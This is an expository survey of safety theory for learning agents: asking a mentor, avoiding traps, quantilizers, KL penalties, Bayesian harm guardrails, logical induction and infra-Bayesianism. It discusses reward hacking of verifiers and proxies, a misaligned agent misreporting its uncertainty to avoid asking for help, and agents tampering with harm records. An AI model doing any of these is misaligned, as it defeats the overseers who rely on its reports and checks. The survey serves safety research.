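A spam filter's answer has little effect on the next message, but an agent's actions change the situations it meets later. Li and colleagues designed KWIK for agents that need to explore. In one of their examples, an agent repeatedly crosses a network of paths and has to learn the cost of each. It provisionally treats an unknown cost as zero, which encourages it to try the path rather than avoid it. According to Plaut, most learning algorithms with theoretical guarantees essentially try all possible behaviours. That works only if the agent can recover from every attempt.

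A *trap* is a state from which the agent cannot recover. Plaut's "Heaven or Hell" problem shows how a trap can defeat learning by trial and error. The agent chooses once between two actions. One leads to a state with a reward of 1 at every later step, the other to a state with a reward of 0 forever, and nothing indicates which is which.

*Regret* is the reward an agent loses compared with a reference policy, here the policy of choosing the good action. Suppose the agent picks Action 1 with probability q, and T steps follow. Its expected regret is (1 − q) · T if Action 1 leads to Heaven, and q · T if it leads to Hell. These add up to T, so in at least one case the agent's expected loss is at least half the available reward. Theorists usually aim for *sublinear* regret, meaning that regret divided by T approaches zero as T grows. No algorithm can achieve this here without further information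 or assumptions.

A high average reward can also hide the danger. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines each round's payoff as the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, and multiplies the payoffs to get the probability of avoiding one in every round. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has a high average payoff, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe for 10,000 rounds is about 1 in 22,000.

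### Learning with a mentor

Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor a limited number of times. They proved that, in general, any algorithm must either keep asking for ever or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But they also gave an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero over time, provided the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless.

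A further theorem from 2025, which Plaut summarises in the agenda, covers agents whose actions affect later states. It has three main assumptions:

- a mentor can demonstrate the right action in the current state;
- what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states, less reliably the less similar they are, which Plaut calls *local generalization*;
- the mentor's policy comes from a class of limited complexity, for example one with a finite VC dimension.

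The algorithm mostly follows a standard learning method, but it asks whenever the current state is too far from every state it has experience of. Its regret and its number of questions are both sublinear in any Markov decision process (the standard type of environment in reinforcement learning), even one with traps and no resets. In "Heaven or Hell", one demonstration is enough.

Sublinear regret limits the risk of falling into a trap. Suppose the mentor earns the maximum reward of 1 per step, and the agent's expected regret over a million steps is 1,000. An agent that falls into a trap with zero reward in the first half of the run loses at least 500,000 in reward, so the probability of this is at most 0.2%. But regret is measured against the mentor, so an agent that follows its mentor into a trap has no regret.

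Local generalization is the demanding assumption because it requires the agent to calculate exactly how similar two states are, which Plaut calls unrealistic. The measure of similarity must also reflect the differences that matter. If a robot's measure rates a kitchen counter with a vase on it as almost the same as an empty one, the robot will not ask for help before it knocks the vase over.

Delegative reinforcement learning, which the MIRI research associate Vanessa Kosoy proposed in 2019, also uses a mentor, but it assumes a finite list of possible environments that includes the true one, instead of a measure of similarity. The agent hands over to this adviser when an action might be a trap in some environment that is still plausible. The adviser must never take an action that sacrifices long-term reward and must choose the best action at least some of the time. Kosoy proved that the agent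 has sublinear regret compared with the best possible policy, so it can end up doing better than its adviser.

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed a pessimistic agent in 2020 that can defer to a mentor. It considers a set of plausible models of the world and picks the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst of them. A larger set makes the agent more cautious. They proved that the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, while the probability that it defers approaches zero. They also proved, under an assumption about the models, that if the agent is pessimistic enough, it is very unlikely to cause any event of a kind that has never happened before. The agent is idealised, because comparing policies across so many models would take far too much computation.

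Both approaches need the true environment to be on the list, so they share the weakness of the tank classifier. Local generalization needs no list of environments, but the designers have to choose the right measure of similarity.

### Learning without a mentor

Liaw and Plaut (2026) studied an agent that has nobody to ask. As Plaut describes the work, the agent has learned a policy in training and now faces a series of states. In each state it can commit to the learned policy or abstain by using a safe fallback, which always earns zero. Committing may earn a positive reward or a very negative one, and an agent that abstains never finds out what it would have earned. The theorem assumes that

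- the agent can measure how far each state is from a typical training state, where committing earns a positive reward;
- the reward for committing changes only gradually with distance (*Lipschitz continuity*);
- the states are i.i.d.

The algorithm divides the states into small regions. Near the training state, the agent commits unless it has enough evidence that a region's reward is negative. Beyond a certain radius, it always abstains, even where committing might be worthwhile. Liaw and Plaut proved that its regret compared with the best policy is sublinear.

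The radius grows with the planned number of steps. Suppose the reward is 1 at the training state and can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance. At a distance of 3 the reward could be as low as −5, so 100 trials there would lose at most 500 in total reward. That is half of what an agent could earn in 1,000 steps at a reward of 1, but only 0.05% of what it could earn in a million.

The agent therefore still learns from its losses, and the assumptions keep those losses tolerable. The assumption of gradual change rules out cases like the edge of a staircase, where a state one centimetre further on is far worse. Because the states are i.i.d., the agent's actions do not influence which states come next, so the model contains no "Heaven or Hell" traps. An agent with no one to ask, in an environment with real traps, would need some other source of information about where they are before its behaviour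 could be guaranteed.

### Experiments with asking and quitting

All these theorems require an agent to recognise unfamiliar situations. Czempin and colleagues (2026), whose experiment Plaut reports, tested this in the CoinRun set-up with the moved coin, but let the agent ask an expert mentor for help. Once asked, the mentor took over for the rest of the level. The researchers compared the reward that several rules for when to ask earned at each rate of asking. Under the baseline rule, the agent decided at random at the start of a level whether to ask.

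Two simple rules did best. Under one, the agent asks when its most probable action has a probability below some threshold. Under the other, it asks with a fixed probability at every step. More sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs did not beat asking at random. Plaut suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those detectors usually have to detect. The result is a reason for caution about the mentor theorem, which assumes that the agent can measure such differences perfectly.

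The fixed-probability rule probably succeeds mainly because longer levels give the agent more chances to ask, rather than because it recognises the changed coin. With a 1% chance of asking per step, an agent asks in about 40% of levels that last 50 steps and 95% of those that last 300, so it gets help mostly when it has been playing for a long time without finding the coin. Plaut notes that this works only because reaching the wall is harmless in CoinRun. If the wall were deadly, help would often come too late. Even the best rules achieved only moderate success.

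The probabilities that language models assign to their answers give some usable information about whether those answers are correct. Plaut and colleagues tested this with 15 models on multiple-choice questions from five datasets. In models fine-tuned for chat, the probabilities were poorly calibrated, so a probability of 90% did not mean a 90% chance of being correct. Correct answers still tended to have higher probabilities, especially in more capable models. A developer could therefore have a model ask when its probability falls below a threshold, but would have to find that threshold by testing.

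In a simpler approach, Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) told language models that use tools, such as web browsers, that they could quit. In the experiment, which Plaut also reports, they ran 12 models on the 144 tasks in the ToolEmu test collection, and another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. One prompt only mentioned the option of quitting. The other required the model to quit in certain situations, such as when it could not rule out negative consequences for any of its possible next actions. The table gives the average change compared with the standard prompt.

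| Added instruction | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The model may quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| The model must quit in listed situations | +0.40 | −0.03 |

With the detailed prompt, safety rose by 13% of the scale and helpfulness fell by 1%. The proprietary models gained more safety, 0.64 on average, though some lost more helpfulness. This is a good result for one added paragraph. But the experiment did not include a prompt that urged caution without mentioning quitting, so the gain may come from the reminder about safety. The scores are also averages over one set of tasks, and they don't establish an upper limit on how often a model will continue when it should have stopped.

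Asking for help also requires enough people to answer, and Plaut accepts that this may become impractical when each supervisor is responsible for many agents. People may also respond too slowly, so the agent needs a safe way to wait. A more basic objection is that a misaligned agent could misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. Plaut agrees that it probably would, and intends the method for training agents, not for catching misaligned ones after release. The aim is to make an agent uncertain about its own objective, so that asking helps it do well.

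## Limiting how far an optimiser departs from trusted behaviour

An agent can cause a distribution shift even when the world doesn't change and there is no adversary. Suppose developers train a program to predict how people would rate a plan, using plans that people have already made and rated. An optimiser then searches for the plan with the highest predicted rating. Ordinary plans rarely get the highest predicted ratings, so the search tends to end at a plan unlike any in the training data, which therefore provides little evidence about how people would rate it.

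The search also favours plans that the predictor overrates. Suppose that ten plans in a million are bad but have higher predicted ratings than all the others. A plan picked at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being one of them, while an optimiser that compares all million is certain to pick one. The optimiser is in effect an adversary against its own objective, searching for the same kind of worst case that defines robust risk.

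### Conservative concepts

Taylor and colleagues illustrate the problem with a system that has to make screwdrivers and has learned what they are from 10,000 examples of screwdrivers and 10,000 of other objects. Tiny screwdrivers are cheaper and easier to produce, and a simple rule that separates the examples may classify them as screwdrivers. The system could then make absurdly tiny ones. Taylor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's explanation that if an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimiser will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

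The proposed remedy is a *conservative concept*, which excludes highly atypical cases. The simplest rule is too loose, but the strictest accepts only the 10,000 screwdrivers in the training set, so the system could never make a new one. Developers could train a second program to tell the system's products from real screwdrivers, and require the system to make products that this program classifies as real. But the program might reject every product because the paint is a slightly different shade.

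Taylor and colleagues also suggest accepting only objects that are unambiguously screwdrivers. For a learner that keeps a list of hypotheses, this could mean accepting an object only when all of them agree that it is a screwdriver, as in KWIK learning. This rule excludes tiny screwdrivers only if some hypothesis on the list depends on size. The agenda does not define a reasonable conservative concept, so there was no exact property for a theorem to guarantee.

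### Quantilizers

Another approach is to make the search less extreme. A system could stop at the first plan that is good enough, but that plan may already be extreme. In an example from the agenda, a system must make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% probability. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which would meet this requirement.

Jessica Taylor proposed choosing at random instead, in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Her *quantilizer* works as follows:

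1. Start from a base distribution γ over actions, for example how likely a person would be to take each one.
2. Rank the actions by expected score.
3. Keep the best actions, up to the point where their probabilities under γ add up to q.
4. Draw one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under γ.

When q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q falls towards 0, it approaches an ordinary optimiser restricted to actions the base distribution can produce.

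Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. Step 4 divides the probability of each remaining action by q, and every other action gets zero, so Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. For any cost function c that is never negative, it follows that

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a)

The expected cost is therefore at most the base distribution's expected cost divided by q. This is the density-ratio inequality with actions in place of situations and W = 1/q. Here developers choose W, which they cannot find out when the world causes the shift. They also don't need to know the cost function, only that its average under the base distribution is low.

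Suppose an action drawn from the base distribution causes a disaster with probability one in a million. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer causes a disaster with probability at most one in ten thousand.

A quantilizer achieves the highest expected score possible if the expected cost must stay within 1/q times the base distribution's for every cost function. This requirement means that no action a can have a probability above γ(a)/q, because the expected cost would otherwise exceed the limit for a cost function that is positive only for a. Under this cap, the way to maximise the expected score is to give the best actions their maximum probability until the total reaches 1, which is what a quantilizer does. A designer who knows more about the costs may be able to achieve a higher score.

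The random draw is essential for limiting the possible loss. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers systems that instead pick the single action with the best weighted sum of score and resemblance to human behaviour. When there are very many possible actions, each one is rare under the base distribution, so picking one with certainty gives an enormous density ratio and no useful limit on the possible loss.

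### Several decisions in a row

The bound covers only one decision. Suppose an agent makes five, each with a separate 0.01-quantilizer, and at each step the highest-scoring action has a probability of 1% under the base distribution, so the agent always takes it. The base distribution would produce the same sequence with probability 0.01^5, or one in ten billion, so the density ratio is ten billion. If the five actions are harmless separately but disastrous together, the agent is certain to cause a disaster that was almost impossible under the base distribution. If the probability of disaster under the base distribution is one in a million, the bound is 10,000, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

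If each step has its own cost and no step affects another, the factor stays at 100. A designer who cannot assume this can quantilize whole plans instead, which also keeps the factor at 100 but leaves much less room for optimisation. If the factor of 100 is spread evenly over five steps, the agent can choose from the best 40% of actions at each step. If it is spread over 1,000 steps, the agent can exclude only the worst 0.5% of actions at each step.

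Sampling whole plans is simple if the base distribution is easy to sample from. Drawing 100 plans and choosing the best gives the same cap of 100, because a plan can be chosen only if it is drawn, and the probability of that is at most 100 times its base probability. Developers use this method, known as best-of-N sampling, to choose among a language model's replies.

### Whether a base distribution can be both safe and useful

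Taylor and colleagues regard the base distribution as the main difficulty. A random action from it has to be safe, and a random action from its best 1% has to be likely to solve the task. These requirements are hard to meet together because the cap limits the probability of success as well as the probability of disaster. Let s be the probability that an action from the base distribution solves the task, and h the probability that it causes a disaster. To succeed almost every time, a quantilizer needs a q of about s or less, so its best bound on the probability of disaster is about h/s.

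If h is one in a million and s is 1%, that bound is one in ten thousand. If s is also one in a million, the bound is 100%. Quantilizers can therefore reliably do what people only occasionally manage, but the guarantee weakens for tasks that people would almost never accomplish.

A base distribution of human actions may also be less safe than it looks. *When to use quantilization* describes butterfly effects, where ordinary actions have large and distant consequences. When people act, the good and bad consequences may roughly cancel on average, but a quantilizer could multiply the bad ones by up to 1/q without multiplying the good ones. Carey proved that if effects missing from the score can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation of the base distribution gives any guarantee. If the possible loss has a known limit, either imitation or ordinary optimisation gives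 the best guarantee.

Quantilizers compare best with imitation when the effects missing from the score can only be harmful. Even then, a quantilizer must raise the expected score steeply to guarantee more than imitation does. If the hidden cost averages 1 point under the base distribution, imitation loses 1 point on average, while the guarantee for q = 0.01 subtracts 100 points from the expected score. The quantilizer must therefore raise the expected score by over 99 points.

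Carey tested approximate quantilizers in three simulated environments with a flawed score. In one, a one-legged robot earned points for leaning forward, although its real task was to hop forward and stay upright. In all three environments, the optimisers exploited the flaw and did worse on the real task than the quantilizers. A 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat imitation with the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving task and a pinball game. Only pinball met the theorem's conditions, and even there the theorem did not strictly apply, because Carey trained networks to imitate the highest-scoring games, and such networks only approximate a quantilizer.

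### Divergence penalties in language-model training

Developers of language models commonly use a softer limit. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, they train a reward model on people's preferences, then adjust the language model π to maximise

(expected reward) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The *reference policy* π_ref is often the model before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over replies y from the new model, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The penalty discourages the model from exploiting errors in the reward model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the trade-off in choosing β. Weakening the penalty lets the model move further from a reference policy that may be mediocre, but also makes it easier for the model to exploit those errors.

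A limit on KL divergence is a much weaker safety bound than a quantilizer's cap, because it limits an average of logarithms. A 0.01-quantilizer has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from its base distribution. Suppose again that the reference causes a disaster with probability one in a million. The quantilizer would cause one at most 0.01% of the time, but a policy with the same divergence could cause one 38% of the time and otherwise behave like the reference.

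*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives a bound for models trained on tasks where a program, the verifier, checks each answer. A *hack* is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. If the model's divergence from the reference is K, its probability of a hack differs from the reference's by at most √(K/2). In an idealised model of training that starts at the reference, K is at most the gain in reward divided by β.

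These limits are loose at realistic values. Raising the share of accepted answers from 50% to 90% takes a divergence of at least 0.37 nats. At that divergence, the bound allows hacks to increase by 43 percentage points, so the entire 40-point improvement could consist of hacks. Moya and colleagues point out that the penalty limits the size of the change but not its direction.

The exact solution of the penalised problem multiplies each reply's reference probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes that replies to the same prompt with equal reward therefore keep their relative probabilities. Suppose the verifier accepts 20% of the reference's answers to a question, and a tenth of those are hacks. If training raises acceptance to nearly 100%, a tenth of the accepted answers are still hacks, but they make up about 10%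 of all answers instead of 2%. Real training may not reach this solution, because all prompts share the same weights. Moya and colleagues give conditions under which training without a penalty increases the share of hacks.

They also proved that no method using only the training record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. As in the impossibility proofs for distribution shift, two opposite answer keys can fit the same record, so a change that removes hacks under one removes correct answers under the other. The guarantee needs outside information, such as human audits of some of the accepted answers. In a language-model experiment, correctness fell as the verifier's reward rose, and a correction based on such audits reversed the fall. The theorem behind the correction assumes that the audits cover every hack the model may produce.

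Another kind of outside information is how closely the learned reward, called the proxy, tracks the true one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) assumes that the two have a known correlation ρ under the reference policy. With both rewards measured in standard deviations, its theorem implies that

true gain ≥ ρ · (proxy gain) − √(1 − ρ²) · √χ²

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average squared distance of the density ratio from 1 under the reference. Suppose ρ is 0.9, the proxy scores are normally distributed, and a quantilizer picks from the best 10%. The proxy gain is 1.75 and χ² is 9, so the true gain is at least 0.27. For the best 1%, the proxy gain rises to 2.67 but χ² rises to 99. The lower bound is then −1.9, which no longer guarantees any improvement. Developers can estimate ρ from rated examples of ordinary behaviour, though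 the sample may miss a rare disaster.

### When the reference is a learned imitation

All these limits are relative to the reference, which for a language model is a learned imitation of human writing. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, showed that a policy can stay close to an imitator without staying close to the people being imitated. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.5%. The people's divergence from the imitator is only 0.005 nats, but a policy that copies the imitator exactly has an infinite divergence from the people. Quantilizers have the same weakness. If people cause a disaster with probability one in a million but the imitator does so with probability one in a thousand, a 0.01-quantilizer built on the imitator guarantees only that the probability of disaster is at most 10%.

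The gap is largest in new situations. Cohen and colleagues studied an ideal imitator based on Solomonoff's theory. After an unprecedented event, the imitator has no evidence of how people would act, so it cannot rule out simple rules such as "from now on, maximise the reward". They proved that a policy with nearly the highest possible reward can then keep its total divergence from the imitator modest, however long it acts. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

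They looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, a language model released in 2023. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. When its divergence from Mixtral was limited to 20 nats over the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, because Mixtral then predicted that the pattern would continue. Another language model judged the original Mixtral's teaching better than the agent's in 89% of comparisons. The experiment confirms that an optimiser can push an imitator into simple, unhuman behaviour with little divergence. It does not test the claim about nearly maximal reward, since silence is simple for other reasons.

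Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Any limit on divergence from the imitator then also holds for divergence from the person, and a quantilizer's cap carries over in the same way. Nobody has found a practical way to compute such an imitator, and the proof requires the true model of the person to be among the hypotheses from the start.

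## Guarantees when the true environment is not among the hypotheses

The pessimistic imitator is safe only if its hypotheses include the true model of the person, and the KWIK learner needs the correct rule in its class. This assumption, called realizability, is almost certainly false in the open world, because an exact description of the world would be far too large for any computer to work with. Some researchers have therefore asked what can still be proved without it.

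### What a grain of truth guarantees

A Bayesian learner starts by giving each hypothesis a *prior probability*. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescales the results to add up to 1. These are the *posterior probabilities*. To predict the next observation, the learner averages the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

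Let w be the prior probability of the true hypothesis, P(D) the probability it gives to a sequence of observations D, and M(D) the probability that the learner's weighted average gives to D. The average includes the true hypothesis with weight w, so

M(D) ≥ w · P(D), and hence ln P(D) − ln M(D) ≤ ln(1/w)

The difference on the left measures how much worse the learner predicted than someone who knew the truth from the start. If w is one in a million, this difference never exceeds 13.8, however long the sequence. Predictions that stayed wrong by a fixed amount would on average add to it at every step, so the learner's predictions must approach the true ones. The observations don't have to be i.i.d. The proof only needs w to be above zero, which is the simplest case of the grain of truth assumption in MIRI's 2016 programme, with k = 1/w.

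Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, describes a stronger theorem of this kind by Blackwell and Dubins, and notes that the agent's predictions converge only for what it observes while following its policy. The agent can keep false beliefs about actions it never tries.

### A bound on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, used Bayesian learning to design a guardrail, a program that rejects an agent's proposed action if the probability of harm may be too high. They compare the hypotheses, which they call theories, to a committee of experts. One member is right, but nobody knows which, and a majority could outvote that member. The highest probability of harm that any member predicts is a safe upper limit. It may also be absurdly high, so the guardrail first removes the theories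 that the data have made very implausible:

1. Rank the theories by posterior probability.
2. Keep each theory whose posterior is at least a share α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. Calculate the probability of harm under each remaining theory, and take the highest.

If α is less than δ · w, then with probability at least 1 − δ the result is at least the true probability of harm at every time and for every action. This is because the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior starts at 1/w and does not rise on average. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The probability that such a price ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ, since otherwise an investor could expect to profit by buying the share and selling it if it reached that price. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true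 theory's posterior never falls below δ · w, and step 2 always keeps the true theory.

Suppose w is 1%, δ is 5% and α is 0.0004. Three theories have posteriors of 90%, 9.99% and 0.01%, and the probability of harm under them is 0.1%, 2% and 90% respectively. Step 2 drops the third theory, so the bound is 2%. An average of all three, weighted by their posteriors, would be 0.3%. In practice the designer has to guess w, and a guess that is too high can make α too large for the theorem to apply.

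For i.i.d. data, a simpler rule picks the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues proved that, after enough observations, this theory's estimate of the probability of harm is never too low, but their theorem does not give the number of observations needed.

Both rules were tested on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a payout exceeds a threshold. The true reward rule was always among the 1,024 possibilities considered. A 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. At high values, it usually underestimated the harm from dangerous actions.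 The bound also applies to only one action at a time. If each action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions is 93%.

The data may also not settle what counts as harm. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when someone records it. They make identical predictions until somebody tampers with the records, so no earlier data can separate them. The guardrail will probably keep both if α is small enough. If the first theory also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper.

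### When every hypothesis is false

If the true environment is not in the class, w is zero and none of these bounds applies. Gelb gives the example of coin flips that land one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. A learner that assumes a coin with a fixed, unknown bias never predicts this sequence well, because each run is longer than all the earlier ones combined.

With only two hypotheses, the learner can also become extremely confident. Suppose the coin lands heads 80% of the time under the first hypothesis and 20% under the second. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by four, and each tail divides them by four. After ten runs there have been 341 heads and 682 tails, so the odds favour the second hypothesis by 4^341 to 1, or about 10^205 to 1. The next 1,024 flips are all heads. The learner predicts tails for the first 341 of them. By the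 end of the run it is more certain of the first hypothesis than it had been of the second, and the next 2,048 flips are all tails.

An estimate of harm can be badly wrong even with i.i.d. data. Bengio and colleagues note that if no theory is true, the posterior concentrates on those closest to the truth in KL divergence. A theory may be close because it predicts ordinary observations well, even if it is wrong about harm. Suppose one theory predicts better than a rival by an average of 0.01 nats per observation, but assigns a probability of 0.1% to harm from some action, while the rival correctly assigns 50%. After 10,000 observations, the odds against the rival are typically about e^100 to 1, so the guardrail drops the rival and reports a bound of 0.1%. Bengio and colleagues list deriving bounds from theories that describe only part of the world as an open problem.

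### Logical induction

A reasoner with limited computing time also cannot work out everything that its hypotheses imply. In standard probability theory, a statement that follows from another must be at least as probable as the other. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so an ideal Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. The MIRI paper *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard for reasoners that have not had time to do the calculation.

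They treat probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 70% means that anyone can buy or sell the share for 70 cents. A slow process proves more and more theorems over time. Traders are polynomial-time programs that decide each day what to buy and sell. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account by the same researchers, a trader *exploits* the market if the possible value of its holdings, judged by what is consistent with the theorems proved so far, grows without limit while its possible losses stay limited. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

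Suppose a program outputs one bit a day, every even-numbered bit is 0, and proving this for any one bit takes a long time. A trader could buy one share in "this bit is 0" for an even-numbered bit when the price is 90 cents or less, then wait for the proof before buying again. It never risks more than 90 cents, and it gains at least 10 cents per share. If the price were that low infinitely often, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor's prices for these bits must eventually stay above 90 cents. The same argument works for 99 cents. The trader doesn't have to predict the odd-numbered bits, so the market can learn one pattern without a hypothesis about everything else.

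The algorithm gives every trader a limited budget and each day finds prices at which their combined trades can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues proved many consequences, including that the prices become logically consistent in the limit. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. If a program always produces outputs in a certain range, the prices come to reflect this in a timely way.

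None of these results bounds the error on any particular day. Under the criterion, a trader can't make unlimited profit but may still make a million dollars. At a profit of 10 cents a share, that allows ten million underpriced statements. The prices could be absurd for the first billion days, because a trader can make only a finite profit in a finite time. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge "poor convergence bounds" and call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". The algorithm also makes no decisions, so its guarantees cover beliefs, not what an agent does with them.

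### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, applies the idea of partial knowledge to agents. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over the set. The set is usually a *credal set*, which is closed and convex, so any mixture of two members is also a member. For a single coin flip, the set could contain every distribution in which the probability of heads is between 0.3 and 0.45.

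Kosoy illustrated the idea on the podcast AXRP (2021) with an infinite sequence of bits. The hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is 0 corresponds to the set of all distributions in which those bits are certain to be 0. The odd-numbered bits can follow any distribution, including one that no computer could calculate.

To turn this into a decision problem, let an agent guess each bit or pass. It gains 1 for a correct guess, loses 1 for a wrong one and gets 0 for passing. The worst-case expected rewards are:

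| Action | Even-numbered bit | Odd-numbered bit |
|---|---|---|
| Guess 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Guess 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Pass | 0 | 0 |

The agent therefore guesses 0 on even bits and passes on odd ones, which guarantees a reward of 500 over 1,000 bits. A Bayesian agent would also learn the even bits, but each of its hypotheses gives definite probabilities for the odd ones. If it guesses whichever value it considers more probable, an adversary that can calculate its predictions can set every odd bit to the opposite value. The Bayesian agent then loses about as much on the odd bits as it gains on the even ones.

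A Bayesian who considers both values equally probable can still make a losing bet, as another of Gelb's examples shows. Bob may bet on a yes-or-no question, winning $1.10 if he is right and losing $1 if he is wrong. There are two possible questions, and he gives "yes" a 50% probability for each, so a bet seems to be worth 5 cents. But Omega, who is very good at predicting both Bob and the answers, picks the question, and chooses one that Bob will get wrong if it can. Bob would be right about both questions only 25% of the time, so his expected result is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1, a loss of about 48 cents. An infra-Bayesian agent's set includes every way in which Omega might pick the question, so it refuses to bet.

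An infra-Bayesian agent can consider many such sets, for example "the even bits are 0", "the even bits are 1" and "the even bits alternate", and learn which one fits. This weakens the realizability assumption, but still requires at least one hypothesis to be correct about the bits it describes. If the 10,000th bit is a 1, the set for "the even bits are 0" no longer contains the real sequence, and its guarantee no longer holds. A set of all distributions would always contain the truth, but in this game it guarantees only the zero reward from passing.

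An agent that applied Bayes' rule separately to each distribution in a set could abandon a plan that it had judged best at the start. Appel and Kosoy's update rule therefore also records the expected reward from outcomes that did not happen, which keeps later choices consistent with the original plan.

### Regret bounds from a prediction market

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, which appeared at the learning-theory conference COLT, proved bounds that hold after a finite number of rounds. In each round the agent picks an action a, and an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for a. The agent then sees an outcome from that distribution and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The best reward that the true hypothesis guarantees per round is

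V* = max over actions a of [ min over allowed distributions of (expected reward) ]

and regret after T rounds is T · V* minus the expected total reward. If several hypotheses are true, a low regret against each means that the agent earns nearly as much as the best of their guarantees. One of the paper's examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities may describe how objects move when the robot pushes them, but people's behaviour needs a set.

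Each hypothesis must allow the same distributions in every round, whatever happened before. If the environment contained a trap, where one mistake could cut off all later reward, a true hypothesis would have to allow zero reward in every round. V* would then be zero, so the bound does not protect against traps.

The agent has to estimate what each action will bring. Appel and Kosoy do this with a simulated prediction market, an idea they took partly from *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and the program sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome. If the odds kept straying far from what a true hypothesis allows, its bettor would reliably profit and would eventually own more than all the wealth in the market, which is impossible. For N hypotheses, the total squared error of the odds, in a standard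 measure called Hellinger distance, is therefore at most

ln(2N/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million hypotheses and δ = 1%, this is about 19, however many rounds follow.

Odds that agree with a true hypothesis can still overestimate the reward. Suppose an action always earns 0.8 and the hypothesis implies only that it earns at least 0.7. An estimate of 0.9 fits the hypothesis but exceeds the real reward. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which profits when the market overestimates rewards. With δ = 1%, the total overestimate over a million rounds is at most about 4,700, or 0.5% of the maximum reward. Logical induction gives no comparable bound for a specified time.

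An agent with good estimates can still have high regret, because an action may bring little reward and also reveal little about which hypothesis is true. The paper measures this difficulty with a *decision-estimation coefficient*, roughly the regret per round an agent can still have when its actions do not distinguish between the plausible hypotheses. In robust linear bandits, where linear equations define the distributions each hypothesis allows, the regret bound grows as √T and in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis class. The bound in Kosoy's earlier *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) grew with the square of the dimension.

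The second application is reinforcement learning in episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret over T episodes is at most

√(H² · S³ · A · T)

For 10 steps, 10 states and 4 actions, this bound falls below the trivial limit of T only after about 400,000 episodes. With 1,000 states, it takes about 400 billion episodes. A household robot would have far more states than that, so a useful bound would have to exploit some structure in its environment.

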